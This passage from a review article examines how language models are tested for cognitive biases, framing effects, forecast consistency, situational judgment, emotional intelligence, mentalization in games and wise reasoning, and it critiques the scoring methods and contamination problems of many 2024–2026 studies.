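The trend in preferences may not apply to later models, since the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested behaved much less like people. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback caused the trend. Another possibility is that the models' training data included the original research, which gives both the typical human answer and the rational one.

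One of their experiments makes this more plausible. Telling models to think like a rational investor increased rational answers to the preference questions by 4.3%. But on three of those questions, adding a summary of the famous research on human biases, with an instruction to avoid them, reduced rational answers by about 29%. Describing the mistakes seems to have made the models more prone to them.

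### Published questions in the training data

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could recall questions, apply the scoring rules and adjust their answers to reach a target score. This is a serious problem for self-descriptions, because a model that knows which answers count as rational can give those answers.

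Performance questions also end up in models' training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on MMLU, a popular set of multiple-choice exam questions, by asking them to fill in hidden parts. The test flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorised on average, but that figure may be too high because a model that knows the subject could guess something close to a missing answer option without having seen the question. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate of partial matches, at 76.6%, but recalled no missing word exactly.

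Zhou and colleagues checked for memorisation by changing names and numbers in three of their tests. In one question, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the model has to work out when it covered half the lake. The tempting answer is 24 days, but the right answer is 47, because the patch doubles on the last day. In the changed version, the patch covers the lake in 24 days, so the right answer is 23.

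Scores changed little for most of the eight models Zhou and colleagues tested. GPT-4o got 0.882 on both versions, and DeepSeek-V2.5 fell from 0.647 to 0.588. All the published scores are multiples of 1/17, which suggests that the test had 17 questions and that no model's score changed by more than two questions. Zhou and colleagues concluded that contamination had little effect.

Answering the new question correctly shows only that a model had not simply memorised "47". A model that had learned to "subtract one day" would also pass, even if it had no habit of checking tempting answers. The check did not include the reasoning models.

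Other researchers made larger changes. Li and colleagues reworded their games and redesigned the payoffs, while Ge and colleagues wrote new gambles similar to the classic ones. These changes make memorised answers less useful, though a model may still recognise a game with four decks and hidden penalties. Bini and colleagues kept the original wording, which makes their comparison with people closer but also makes memorised answers more likely to affect their results.

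*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to generate 24,500 new questions from handwritten templates. Two people checked a tenth of them and judged 98.54% of that sample valid. GPT-4 Turbo performed best of the 14 models tested, perhaps partly because it had written the questions. New wording makes memorised answers much less useful, though a sunk-cost or probability problem keeps its familiar structure.

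### Scores near the ceiling

A test is of little use for comparing models if they all get everything right, even when the questions are new. All six models in Zhou and colleagues' detailed comparison scored 1.00 on the Cognitive Reflection Test, the everyday card problem and a test of hindsight bias. Identical scores cannot correlate with anything else, so researchers cannot use them to find out whether a test predicts good work.

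Including weaker models restores the differences, but general ability could explain them, just as intelligence could explain much of a person's CART score. Zhou and colleagues found that, across their original 20 models, scores in different areas generally rose together and larger models did better.

Short tests also distinguish poorly between strong models when the models score below the maximum. On a six-question test of revising conclusions in light of new information, o1 scored 0.67 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.50, a difference of one question.

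STEER dealt with the ceiling effect by sorting questions into grades of difficulty. GPT-4 Turbo did very well up to grade 5 but no better than chance from grade 9 upwards. That result is out of date, but the method still works if researchers keep adding harder questions. Harder questions may test a different skill, though. STEER's upper grades test game theory by asking for a player's best response to an opponent's strategy. The bat-and-ball question needs only simple arithmetic, but people who could easily have found the right answer still get it wrong.

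## Framing experiments on language models

In a framing test, the tester describes the same facts in two ways and checks whether the model's answers agree, so there is no answer key for the model to memorise. Researchers ran many such tests in 2026, and their results range from almost no effect to a near-complete change of answer. Much of this variation comes from how they scored the answers and whether their paired wordings meant the same thing.

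### The disease problem

The best-known framing test is the disease problem, which also appears in the A-DMC, the test battery for adults. Tversky and Kahneman introduced it in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They gave 152 students the version about lives saved, in which one program saves 200 of 600 people for certain and the other saves either everyone or nobody, depending on chance. Of these students, 72% chose the safe program.

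A second group of students read the version about deaths, in which 400 people die under the safe program. Only 22% of them chose that program.

Both programs save 200 people on average, so neither choice is a mistake. The inconsistency is the 50-point difference between the groups. Each student saw only one wording, so the result describes the group, not any one student. The A-DMC gives both wordings to the same person. Researchers can give a single model each wording many times and measure the gap for that model.

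### Signed, absolute and one-sided scores

Researchers can score such a gap in three ways. A signed score includes the gap's direction. For the disease problem, it is the percentage of safe choices under the gain wording (lives saved) minus the percentage under the loss wording (deaths), so a positive score means a shift in the same direction as people's. An absolute score measures only the gap's size. A one-sided score counts only shifts in the same direction as people's and treats every other result as resistance to framing.

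| | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Signed score | Absolute score | One-sided score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in 1981 | 72% | 22% | +50 | 50 | 50 |
| Model A | 70% | 50% | +20 | 20 | 20 |
| Model B | 50% | 70% | −20 | 20 | 0 |
| Model C | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wording affects Model B as much as it affects Model A, but on a one-sided score Model B looks as resistant as Model C. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper et al., 2025) used one-sided scoring on 45 models. In one example, a patient must choose between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. Choosing the second surgeon counts as biased, because 89% of the first surgeon's patients survive. A model that always preferred the surgeon described by deaths would pass this question, even though it would also be reacting to the wording. The two surgeons also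 have different survival rates, so the question partly tests arithmetic.

The other two scores also have weaknesses. Signed scores can cancel out, so a model that shifts 20 points one way on one question and 20 points the other way on the next will average zero. Absolute scores avoid this problem, but chance inflates them. If a model ignores the wording and picks between two options at random, and a researcher asks it ten times in each wording, the absolute gap will average about 18 points. Researchers therefore need both scores, as well as a measure of how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same.

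### Gain and loss wordings

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026), the closest copy of the disease problem, found large framing effects in the same direction as in humans. Its four scenarios put 600 people, $600,000, 600 pieces of equipment or 600 hectares at risk. Each scenario had a gain and a loss version, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. Each model made 120 choices under each wording.

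In some conditions, the model could first read up to four of seven cards about the options, on topics such as cost, timing and side effects. The table shows the results without cards and the gap with four cards.

| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap without cards | Gap with four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
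| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

Four of the six gaps are larger than the students' gap in 1981. The cards reduced most of them, but this doesn't prove that better-informed models are less affected by wording. Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble. The models already chose the safe option nearly every time under the gain wording, so these reasons could only make that choice more common under the loss wording, which would narrow the gap.

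Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, reported a result in the opposite direction. Kraishan gave seven models 30 workplace decisions, five for each of six biases, each in a control version and a version designed to trigger the bias. The models answered each version ten times on a scale with 7 or 11 options. The score was the shift in the average answer between the two versions, as a share of the whole scale. A shift of three steps on an 11-option scale, which spans ten steps, scores 0.3. A positive score means the average shifted in the direction the bias shifts human answers.

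The average framing score was −0.336, so the models' answers moved about a third of the scale in the direction opposite to people's. Only anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, had a positive score (+0.163). All seven models leaned away from the human direction on loss aversion, confirmation bias and sticking to a failing plan, but with only five questions per bias, none of these reversals was statistically reliable. The models showed almost none of the sixth bias, judging events as more likely when they come easily to mind.

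Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences may have weakened the human bias in earlier models and then reversed it in later ones. But the age of the models is unlikely to explain the conflict with Chandramouli and Gernand, because both experiments included a Qwen3 model that answered without reasoning. It shifted 69 points in the human direction in one experiment and in the opposite direction in the other.

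The difference may come from the task, since choosing between a sure thing and a gamble isn't the same as rating a plan on a scale. It could also come from the scoring. Kraishan took the questions from an existing benchmark, along with a setting for each that specifies which direction counts as human-like. If a setting is wrong, a human-like shift would look like a reversal. The benchmark's creators had reported human-like biases in their own tests, which is a reason to check the reversal with other questions.

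In a third experiment, reported in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights. They described the same odds in different ways, such as an 80% chance of success or a 20% chance of not succeeding, and asked seven models whether the person should go ahead. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

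The answer changed in 32.4% of cases. It switched directly between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of cases, so nearly all the changes involved "uncertain". In 92% of the changes, when the wording mentioned failure, the model moved either from "uncertain" to "no" or from "yes" to "uncertain". Most people would probably react the same way, which is further evidence against a general reversal.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

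Kraishan tested whether reasoning helps models resist framing effects, which psychologists often attribute to quick, intuitive thinking. Kraishan compared models with and without reasoning and varied how much reasoning they could do. The reasoning models were no less biased. Their absolute scores across the six biases were 0.031 higher on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and more reasoning did not reliably lower the scores.

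The experiment covered only a narrow range of lengths, though. With a limit of 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words), Claude Haiku 4.5 used 620 on average. GPT-5.1 used about 118 whatever the limit, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. The results therefore provide little evidence about a model that reasons about a decision for several pages.

Ge and colleagues compared reasoning models with conversational ones in a gambling experiment. They found that switching between gain and loss versions of a gamble had little effect on reasoning models' choices, but affected conversational models more than it affected people. However, their consistency formula gives a model a higher score for reversing its choice between the two versions, which makes sense only if the loss version turns each gain into a loss of the same size.

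Suppose the gain version offers a certain $60 or a 70% chance of $100, and the loss version offers a certain loss of $60 or a 70% chance of losing $100. A player who always picks the option with the better average payoff will gamble in the first case and accept the certain loss in the second. The formula scores this player as perfectly consistent. It gives the lowest possible score to a cautious player who avoids both gambles, even though the two versions have different outcomes and that player's choices are coherent. The result shows that reasoning models follow average payoffs, but it is weaker evidence that they resist a change of wording.

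### Emotional stories and explicit rules

*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) found that wording had almost no effect on models' decisions. Eight models decided nine cases about loans, university grades and emergency care by following written rules. In one case, the rules required a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant had 672, so the right decision was to refuse. One version added a vivid story about the applicant's hardship. Another added a passage of similar length about something irrelevant, such as a botanical garden.

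Across 16,564 responses, the emotional stories changed the rate of favourable decisions by −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.7 to +1.4. The models did respond to relevant facts. When the researchers changed one, such as raising the credit score to 700, the models made the right decision 82% of the time.

Chun and Elkins also made the task harder by removing the rules against considering personal stories and putting the story among the facts of the case. The shift was +2.4 points, with an interval of −1.1 to +5.8. They call this negligible because it is below their 3-point limit, but the interval extends well past that limit.

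The credit threshold stayed in place, so a model could still find the right answer by comparing two numbers. In a separate case without such a threshold, the models had to judge whether a student had made "substantial progress", and the emotional story shifted decisions by +8.2 points. The interval, −1.5 to +17.9, is too wide to establish an effect, but an explicit rule may still explain most of the stability.

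A further trial used stories that another model had written to be as persuasive as possible. The average shift was only +0.6 points, but the decisions differed in 43% of matched pairs, compared with 2.9% in the main experiment. If Chun and Elkins calculated both figures the same way, many decisions changed in opposite directions and cancelled out, so the small signed average greatly understates how unstable the decisions were.

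Chun and Elkins say that the effect is about 100 times smaller than in people, citing studies of jurors who were told to disregard evidence. That ratio is a rough guess because no people took this test. Many bank clerks would also refuse a loan to someone with a score of 672 when the rule requires 680, even if the applicant told them a sad story.

### Whether two wordings are equivalent

A changed answer is an error only if the two wordings give the same information, and even the disease problem doesn't fully meet this condition. "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean at least 200. "400 people will die" is harder to read so optimistically. Speakers also choose their words for a reason, as the A-DMC's developers acknowledge, and a listener may reasonably learn something from the choice.

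The largest effect in these experiments comes from a pair of wordings with a more serious version of this problem. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to vote for A or B, 20 times in each wording. In the first wording, A voters survive regardless, and B voters die if fewer than half of people vote B. B received 4.3% of the votes. In the second wording, B voters die if more than half vote A, and everyone survives if more than half vote B. B received 68.8% of the votes.

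Wang and Zhang provide a table to show that the two versions are logically equivalent, which is nearly true. A minor difference is that if exactly half the people vote B, the B voters are spared in the first version, while the second does not specify the outcome. More importantly, the first version states that every living human is voting and that A is safe, while readers of the second have to work out both.

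The best vote also depends on how other people will vote. A is always safe for the voter, and the main reason to vote B is to help protect other B voters. Someone who reads that everyone survives if most people vote B may expect more people to vote B, which would make voting B safer and more useful. A change of vote could therefore reflect a sensible prediction about how other readers of the same message will vote. The experiment shows that wording strongly affects how models vote, but not how much of the 64.5-point difference is a mistake.

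Kim, Bean and colleagues ran into a different difficulty with leading questions in *Framing QA* (2026), which tested nine open models on cases from law, finance and medicine. In one legal case, someone wants to sue a large chain whose local branch has closed, and the model must recognise that the problem concerns court procedure. The benchmark asks about each case in dozens of ways, including "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?"

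Kim and colleagues conclude that a model can have strong average accuracy and almost no consistency, but their yes-or-no results don't show strong average accuracy. The models averaged only 52% to 61%, when guessing would give 50%. No model answered every version correctly for even one case, but each case had about 63 versions. Even a model that was right 95% of the time, with errors spread at random, would answer all 63 correctly in only about 4% of cases. We should therefore expect a score of zero from models that are close to guessing.

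The multiple-choice results are more useful. The models averaged 48% to 60% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The share of cases in which they answered every version correctly ranged from 1.4% for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 35.2% for Phi-4. Accuracy was 55% to 62% on neutral questions, 70% to 90% on questions that named the right answer, and 48% to 62% on questions that named a wrong one. Leading questions clearly affected the models, mostly by making them more likely to choose the suggested answer.

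Some of the yes-or-no versions are not equivalent. Adding "correct?" to a statement suggests that the speaker believes it. "No" is also ambiguous because it can mean "no, that's wrong" or "no, it isn't a courts question". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) similarly warns that questions beginning "Is it not correct that...?" can encourage a model to agree.

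Other versions add a reason. In one, the model must answer whether the case is a courts question "based on the user's dissatisfaction" with the closed shop. The benchmark scores "no" as correct because the reason is a bad one, even though the case is a courts question. A model that answers "yes" may have classified the case correctly and ignored the reason.

Zhang and colleagues' pairs are the most convincing of the group. An 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of not succeeding are the same odds, and two people checked all 240 scenarios for other differences. Someone who mentions failure may be more worried, but the odds are explicit, so an adviser learns nothing new about them from the worry. When the researchers converted both wordings to a standard statement of the probability, the share of changed answers fell from 34.2% to 6.7% on the questions they retested. This is strong evidence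 that the wording of the odds caused most of the changes.

### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the explanation is that "framing" covers several kinds of change. One experiment may test whether a model treats "200 saved" and "400 dead" as the same outcome, another whether a sad story changes its answer, and a third whether a suggestion in the question does. There is little reason to expect a model's score on one to predict its scores on the others. In Chun and Elkins's own results, for example, seven of the eight models did not follow the rules when the prompt simply told them to approve the request.

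An explicit rule also reduces the effect of wording. In the loan case, the rule settles the decision. In the disease problem, the average outcomes are equal and the problem doesn't specify how much risk to accept, so even a small effect of wording can determine the answer. The same model will therefore show more resistance to framing on clear-cut cases than on close calls.

Random variation between answers can look like a framing effect too. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), models gave inconsistent answers 7.0% of the time when the wording changed and 4.2% of the time when it stayed the same, so more than half of the apparent effect would have occurred without a change in wording. Zhang and colleagues checked for this with three of their models and found that changing the wording caused far more inconsistency than repeating the same wording.

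Earlier messages in a conversation can also affect how biased a model's answers are. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested eight models on nine biases, including framing, and added a neutral user message before the question. The added message raised the average absolute bias score in seven models and lowered it in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most framing experiments use one isolated question, so their results may not apply to a long conversation.

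Age and size explain some of the differences but not all. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, changed its advice in 63% of Zhang and colleagues' cases, and GPT-5 did so in 33%. But GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better than GPT-5, at 29%. In *Framing QA*, larger models generally did better on misleading multiple-choice questions than smaller models from the same family. All nine models in that study had at most 70 billion parameters and answered without reasoning, so their results are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

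Reasoning may affect models' sensitivity to wording more than either. In Wang and Zhang's vote, changing the wording raised the share of B answers from 5% to 81% with reasoning off, and from 0.3% to 25% with it on. But the two groups contained different models, so something other than reasoning could have caused the difference.

### Forecast accuracy and consistency in the same system

These faults may not show up in a forecasting score. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance when asked whether a mayor will win re-election, and also 60% when asked whether the mayor will lose. The mayor wins. The model's Brier score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the benchmark asked about winning, and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it asked about losing. A consistent model that answered 60% and 40% would score 0.16 on either question. A benchmark that asks only one of the questions can't show that a model's forecasts contradict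 each other.

This can also make a model look better than it is across a whole benchmark. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) notes that most events in its forecasting dataset did not happen, which favours models that tend to give low probabilities. If 20% of the events happen, a model that answers 30% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.17. If every question instead asks whether the event will *not* happen and the model still answers 30%, its score worsens to 0.41.

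In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy and consistency of one forecasting system. They gave GPT-5.1 access to news searches and tested it on 1,587 ForecastBench questions. Another model wrote related questions, including the opposite of each original. The system's Brier score was 0.152, and its average squared error on pairs of opposite questions was 0.047. If this error is the squared difference between the sum of the two probabilities and 100%, the typical difference was about 22 percentage points.

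Ge and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 gave almost the same answers whether their gambles were framed as gains or losses, while Kraishan found that framing shifted its answers in the opposite direction from people's. The tests differ too much to rank these results, but doing well on one doesn't guarantee doing well on the others.

Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model to compare the system's forecasts and explanations for related questions and correct them. The Brier score improved by 9%, to 0.138, and the error on opposite questions fell by 89%, so accuracy and consistency can improve together. The researchers also tried simpler methods, and the table shows how each changed the Brier score and the combined inconsistency across opposite questions and sets of mutually exclusive outcomes. Negative figures are improvements.

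| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Trained correction model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest adjustment that obeys the rules of probability | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained model asked to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| Platt scaling, a standard calibration correction | +1.7% | +28% |

Averaging ten forecasts improved both accuracy and consistency, as Zhu and colleagues' account of human judgment would predict if each forecast acts like an extra example. The untrained model removed every inconsistency but made the forecasts less accurate, so consistency does not guarantee accuracy. A developer who compared only Brier scores would choose the average over the smallest adjustment, even though the average left more than half of the inconsistency in place.

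## Tests of perspective-taking and wise reasoning

A model can give accurate and consistent forecasts and still overlook what the people affected by a decision know or want. Some tests of perspective-taking compare a model's choices with an answer key, and others rate the reasoning behind the choices. A recent experiment uses economic games in which players who predict their opponent well earn more, so it needs neither a key nor raters.

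### Situational judgment tests

In a situational judgment test, people read about an awkward situation, usually at work, and choose the response they think is best. Employers use these tests to select staff. According to *Situational Judgment Tests as a method for measuring personality*, the scores predict outcomes such as job performance and leadership, with correlations of about .20 to .30.

Test writers often start from situations that people in the job have faced. *QEPro* describes a test for French managers built from situations collected in banks, pharmaceutical companies and other workplaces. Test writers then add several possible responses and try to keep the best one from being obvious. In *Assessing distinguishable social skills in medical admission*, developers wrote 15 situations and chose among them based on whether experts rated them similarly and whether they separated test-takers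 in a trial. Two outside experts then judged which quality each situation was meant to test.

The last step is to create the answer key. According to *Situational judgment test validity*, developers often base it on the opinions of experts in the field.

*Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) tested five chatbots on a German teamwork test that describes 12 situations and offers four responses to each. In one situation, two teammates are arguing about how to do a shared task. The responses are to suggest a mediator, postpone the discussion, try to refute the other person's arguments or insist on one's own solution. Test-takers mark one response as best and one as worst. For the answer key, 109 team-development consultants had rated the effectiveness of every response on a five-point scale.

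Each choice earns a point if it matches the key and loses one if it reverses the key. If the consultants rated the mediator highest and insisting lowest, someone who marks those two as best and worst gets 2 points, and someone who reverses them gets −2. Choosing either of the middle responses earns nothing. Scores for the whole test run from −24 to 24, and random answers average 0.

Each chatbot took the test ten times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4, Microsoft Copilot 17.5 and You.com's assistant 16.8. All three did significantly better than 276 people applying to become pilots, who averaged 14.2. ChatGPT (14.5) and Gemini (13.9) did about as well as the applicants. The applicants were a demanding comparison because people applying for a job they want tend to do well on these tests. The answer key is available only on request, so the chatbots are unlikely to have memorised it.

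These results are out of date because newer models have long since replaced all five. Current models would probably score at least as high, leaving little room at the top of the scale to tell them apart.

### Perspective-taking or common norms

A high score means that a model agrees with the consultants. The model could do so by working out how each colleague would react, or by knowing how good colleagues are generally supposed to behave. The test gives little reason to work out individual reactions, because the two arguing teammates have no names, history or private worries. The generally accepted answer is therefore usually the best one available.

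The chatbots' answers also suggest that they relied on general norms. When they rated the effectiveness of every response, their ratings correlated .81 on average with the consultants' ratings but .90 with one another's. In one of the 12 situations, 59% of the applicants found the best response, while the chatbots missed it in all 50 attempts. Chatbots that worked out each situation afresh would be less likely to make the same mistake every time. However, Copilot and ChatGPT ran on closely related models, which explains part of the agreement more simply.

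Psychologists have similar doubts about what human scores mean. *Situational Judgment Tests as a method for measuring personality* reports little consensus on what these tests measure. *Using selection tests to hire autistic employees* mentions personality and general mental ability, and possibly social intelligence, as candidates. A test can predict job performance without anyone knowing why, but a chatbot's score is hard to interpret if we don't know what the test measures.

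The consultants' authority is also open to question. They had almost 16 years of experience on average, but Mittelstädt and colleagues cite no evidence that teams did better when they followed the consultants' advice. Experience can be a poor guide to skill. The philosopher Swartwood reports in *Can We Measure Practical Wisdom?* that teachers' experience is a weak predictor of how much their students learn.

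The scoring key also reflects a particular culture. Mittelstädt and colleagues point out that a high score means agreement with Western experts. Asking a third colleague to settle a quarrel may be sensible in one office and humiliating in another. The A-DMC's social-norms task has the same problem. Developers can build a separate test for each culture, as the French team did, but a model that advises people worldwide would need many keys.

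### Emotional-intelligence tests

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports how six models did on five tests of understanding and managing emotions. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies. The researchers collected the models' answers in December 2024 and January 2025, so the results don't cover models released since then.

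The right answers come from a theory in one test and from experts in another. In a question from the first test, a supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses the emotion Alfonso most likely feels. The answer key is based on a theory that links each emotion to a type of situation, so the right answer is presumably relief. For the second test, experts chose the most effective action in situations such as starting a job where nobody is friendly.

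| Task | Source of the key | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most effective action | Experts | 52% | 78% |
| Naming an emotion | Theory of emotions | 60% | 78% |
| Naming a mixture of emotions | Theory and earlier data | 67% | 85% |
| Choosing helpful thoughts at work | List of helpful and harmful strategies | 56% | 86% |
| Responding to other people's emotions at work | Theory of conflict management | 45% | 75% |

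The models' lead probably doesn't come from memorised questions. The full question lists for the first three tests are online, while the questions about helpful thoughts are protected by copyright. Yet the lead was larger on the two workplace tests than on the other three.

The instructions may explain part of it. The workplace tests ask what test-takers would think or do, and an honest person may admit to brooding over a boss's criticism. On the test of helpful thoughts, people choose two thoughts from a list of four, two of which are helpful. Random choices would score 50% on average, and people scored 56%. It seems unlikely that people know so little about which thoughts are helpful, so many were probably describing their own habits. A model has no boss and can simply choose the recommended thoughts.

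The human scores are also imprecise. Schlegel and colleagues gave the five tests to new participants, using shorter versions of two, and four of the tests had reliabilities between .41 and .57. Scores this unreliable can be used to compare group averages, but they are a poor measure of any one person.

In the second part of the study, ChatGPT-4 wrote new questions and answers for all five tests. The 467 participants found the new versions about as hard as the originals on average, but some tests changed a lot in difficulty. On the test of effective actions, scores rose from 69% on the original to 93% on the new version. On the test of mixed emotions, they fell from 68% to 47%, which could mean that the new questions were harder or that people disagreed with ChatGPT's answers.

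### Predicting an opponent in a game

Someone who can predict what another person is likely to do may still fail to use that prediction. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two games in which players have to use their beliefs about an opponent. The players were 251 people and 2,099 AI agents. Each agent was a separate run of one of four models, so the large number of agents gives little information about how models in general differ.

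In the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking otherwise. The model or person played the employee for 150 rounds. The employer was a program that predicted the employee's choices from earlier rounds and accounted for the employee's reactions to its inspections. The table shows average earnings per round, with the human figure calculated from the published results.

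| Player | Asked only to choose | Asked to predict the employer first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |
| People | 27.3 | not tested |

When prompted only for a choice, DeepSeek shirked in 99% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 95%. An employer that tracks past choices will soon inspect such an employee nearly every time, so these models were not acting on a sensible prediction of the employer's behavior.

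Asking for a prediction raised the earnings of all three models that received this prompt. But only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices better than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance, and Gemini did significantly worse. Both probably still earned more because they varied their choices more, which made them harder to exploit. Higher earnings alone therefore don't show that a model used a correct belief.

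Sohail and colleagues compared the choices with several patterns of play to get better evidence. A player might repeat choices that have worked, respond to the opponent's usual choices, or also account for how the opponent will react to the player's own choices. Of these patterns, the last was the best fit for people and GPT-5. It was also the best fit for GPT-4.1 and Gemini when they had to make predictions, even though Gemini's predictions were poor. The match for GPT-5 was imperfect, since it changed its choice in 53% of rounds, compared with 43% for a simulated player using this pattern.

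The second game was rock-paper-scissors, which only DeepSeek, GPT-5 and people played. The researchers replaced the three moves with letters for the models, because models tend to favour certain moves in the ordinary version. The three opponents were programs. The simplest did not anticipate the player's moves, the next did, and the most sophisticated also allowed for the player anticipating it. The best approach is to think one step further than the opponent.

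GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three programs. A win was worth 1 point and a loss −1. With each step up in the program's sophistication, GPT-5's average score per round rose by about 0.06 points, while people's fell by 0.03 and DeepSeek's by 0.23. A statistical analysis of the choices suggested that GPT-5 stayed one step ahead of every program, while people and DeepSeek clearly did so only against the simplest one.

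This is fairly good evidence that GPT-5 used a belief about its opponent. However, players who stayed one step ahead more often did not score reliably higher in any group. For GPT-5, this may be because the runs were too similar for a difference to show. The comparison with people was also uneven, because the models saw a list of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, whereas people had to remember the earlier rounds and choose within three or four seconds.

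Sohail and colleagues tested the models between August and October 2025, so newer models may do better. The more important limit is that the opponents were programs with fixed rules. A player could beat them by spotting patterns in a few possible moves, which takes a different kind of understanding from working out why a bereaved client refuses to sign a form.

### The Berlin paradigm and wise-reasoning measures

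Many decisions have no opponent to beat and no agreed answer, so psychologists who study wisdom have tried to rate how people reason about them.

In the Berlin wisdom paradigm, which Paul Baltes, Ursula Staudinger and colleagues developed, people think aloud about a difficult problem. One problem concerns a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. Trained raters judge the answers on five criteria:

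- factual knowledge about life
- knowledge of how to deal with its problems
- attention to a person's stage and circumstances of life
- tolerance of different values
- recognition and handling of uncertainty

One highly rated answer begins by saying marriage is usually a bad idea for a 15-year-old girl. It then allows for exceptions, such as a terminal illness, the death of her parents or a culture with different values, and adds that one should think about how to talk to her.

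Igor Grossmann and colleagues introduced a related measure in 2010. People discuss a conflict between individuals or groups, and raters judge whether they do things such as recognize the limits of their knowledge, consider other perspectives, acknowledge that things may change, and look for a compromise. To check the measure, Grossmann's team asked wisdom researchers and counselling professionals to rank the answers, then compared the rankings with the ratings. Agreement would show that the raters and these experts value the same things, but not that people with high ratings make better decisions.

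Some evidence links this kind of reasoning to behaviour. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, including Grossmann (2026), report that people who reason in this way are more cooperative and more concerned with the common good. Cooperation is a useful sign, but it is only one part of deciding well.

Rating spoken answers takes a lot of work, so researchers also use questionnaires. In the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, people recall a difficult conflict, reconstruct it with the help of questions, and report how they reasoned about it. This ties their answers to a real event, but they may remember having been more open-minded than they were. For the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale, people rate how much they agree with 39 general statements, for example that they try to imagine being in someone's place before criticising them.

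Swartwood objects that people could respond to such statements identically and still make very different decisions. Self-report also works poorly for intellectual humility, because people who don't recognise the limits of their knowledge will have trouble reporting that failure. Self-report would be an even weaker test for models, whose self-descriptions contradicted one another in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark.

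Swartwood also criticises the rated measures, using chess as an example. Asking people to find the best move in a given position is a good test of chess skill, because the results correlate with tournament rankings. Early research found that experts did not think further ahead than novices, though one might expect them to. Researchers could discover this only because a game of chess has a clear winner. A similar problem arises in teaching. In a large American study, raters watched videos of lessons and scored good practices such as useful feedback, but these scores did not significantly predict how much the students learned.

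Nobody has checked measures of wisdom against good decisions in this way. Swartwood suggests that a clever anthropology student could have given the highly rated answer about the 15-year-old and still have no idea what to tell her. Swartwood doubts that a proper check will ever be possible, because no set of rules can specify the right decision in every situation.

That conclusion may be too pessimistic, because many partial checks can together support construct validity. The evidence about cooperation could be one of these checks, but several more would be needed before a high rating could count as evidence of good judgment.

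### The case that models lack wise metacognition

Johnson and colleagues argue that wisdom is for problems that calculation cannot solve, such as those where conflicting goals can't be measured on a common scale or the possible outcomes can't all be listed. People deal with such problems partly through rules of thumb, stories about what might happen, and formal procedures. These methods often conflict. For example, "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both sensible rules, and someone has to decide which one applies.

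Making that decision takes metacognition, which means monitoring and managing one's own thinking. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague. She recognises that she doesn't understand the patient's symptoms and that the colleague knows the patient's history better. She asks for his view, considers whether the patient's unusual situation limits its relevance, and adopts it. The next section covers experiments on deciding when to rely on someone else.

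Johnson and colleagues believe that this kind of metacognition is the weak point of current AI. They accept that models have simple forms of it, such as sorting mathematical problems by the method needed and, on easier problems, judging whether a step was helpful. But they cite studies in which models invented answers instead of admitting ignorance, and misjudged their own abilities and the strength of their evidence.

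These studies support only part of the argument. They concern how well models know their own limits, and provide little evidence about whether models seek out other people's views or balance competing interests. They also date from 2024 and 2025, so they may not describe current models well. The broader claim that models lack the strategies people use remains a plausible hypothesis.

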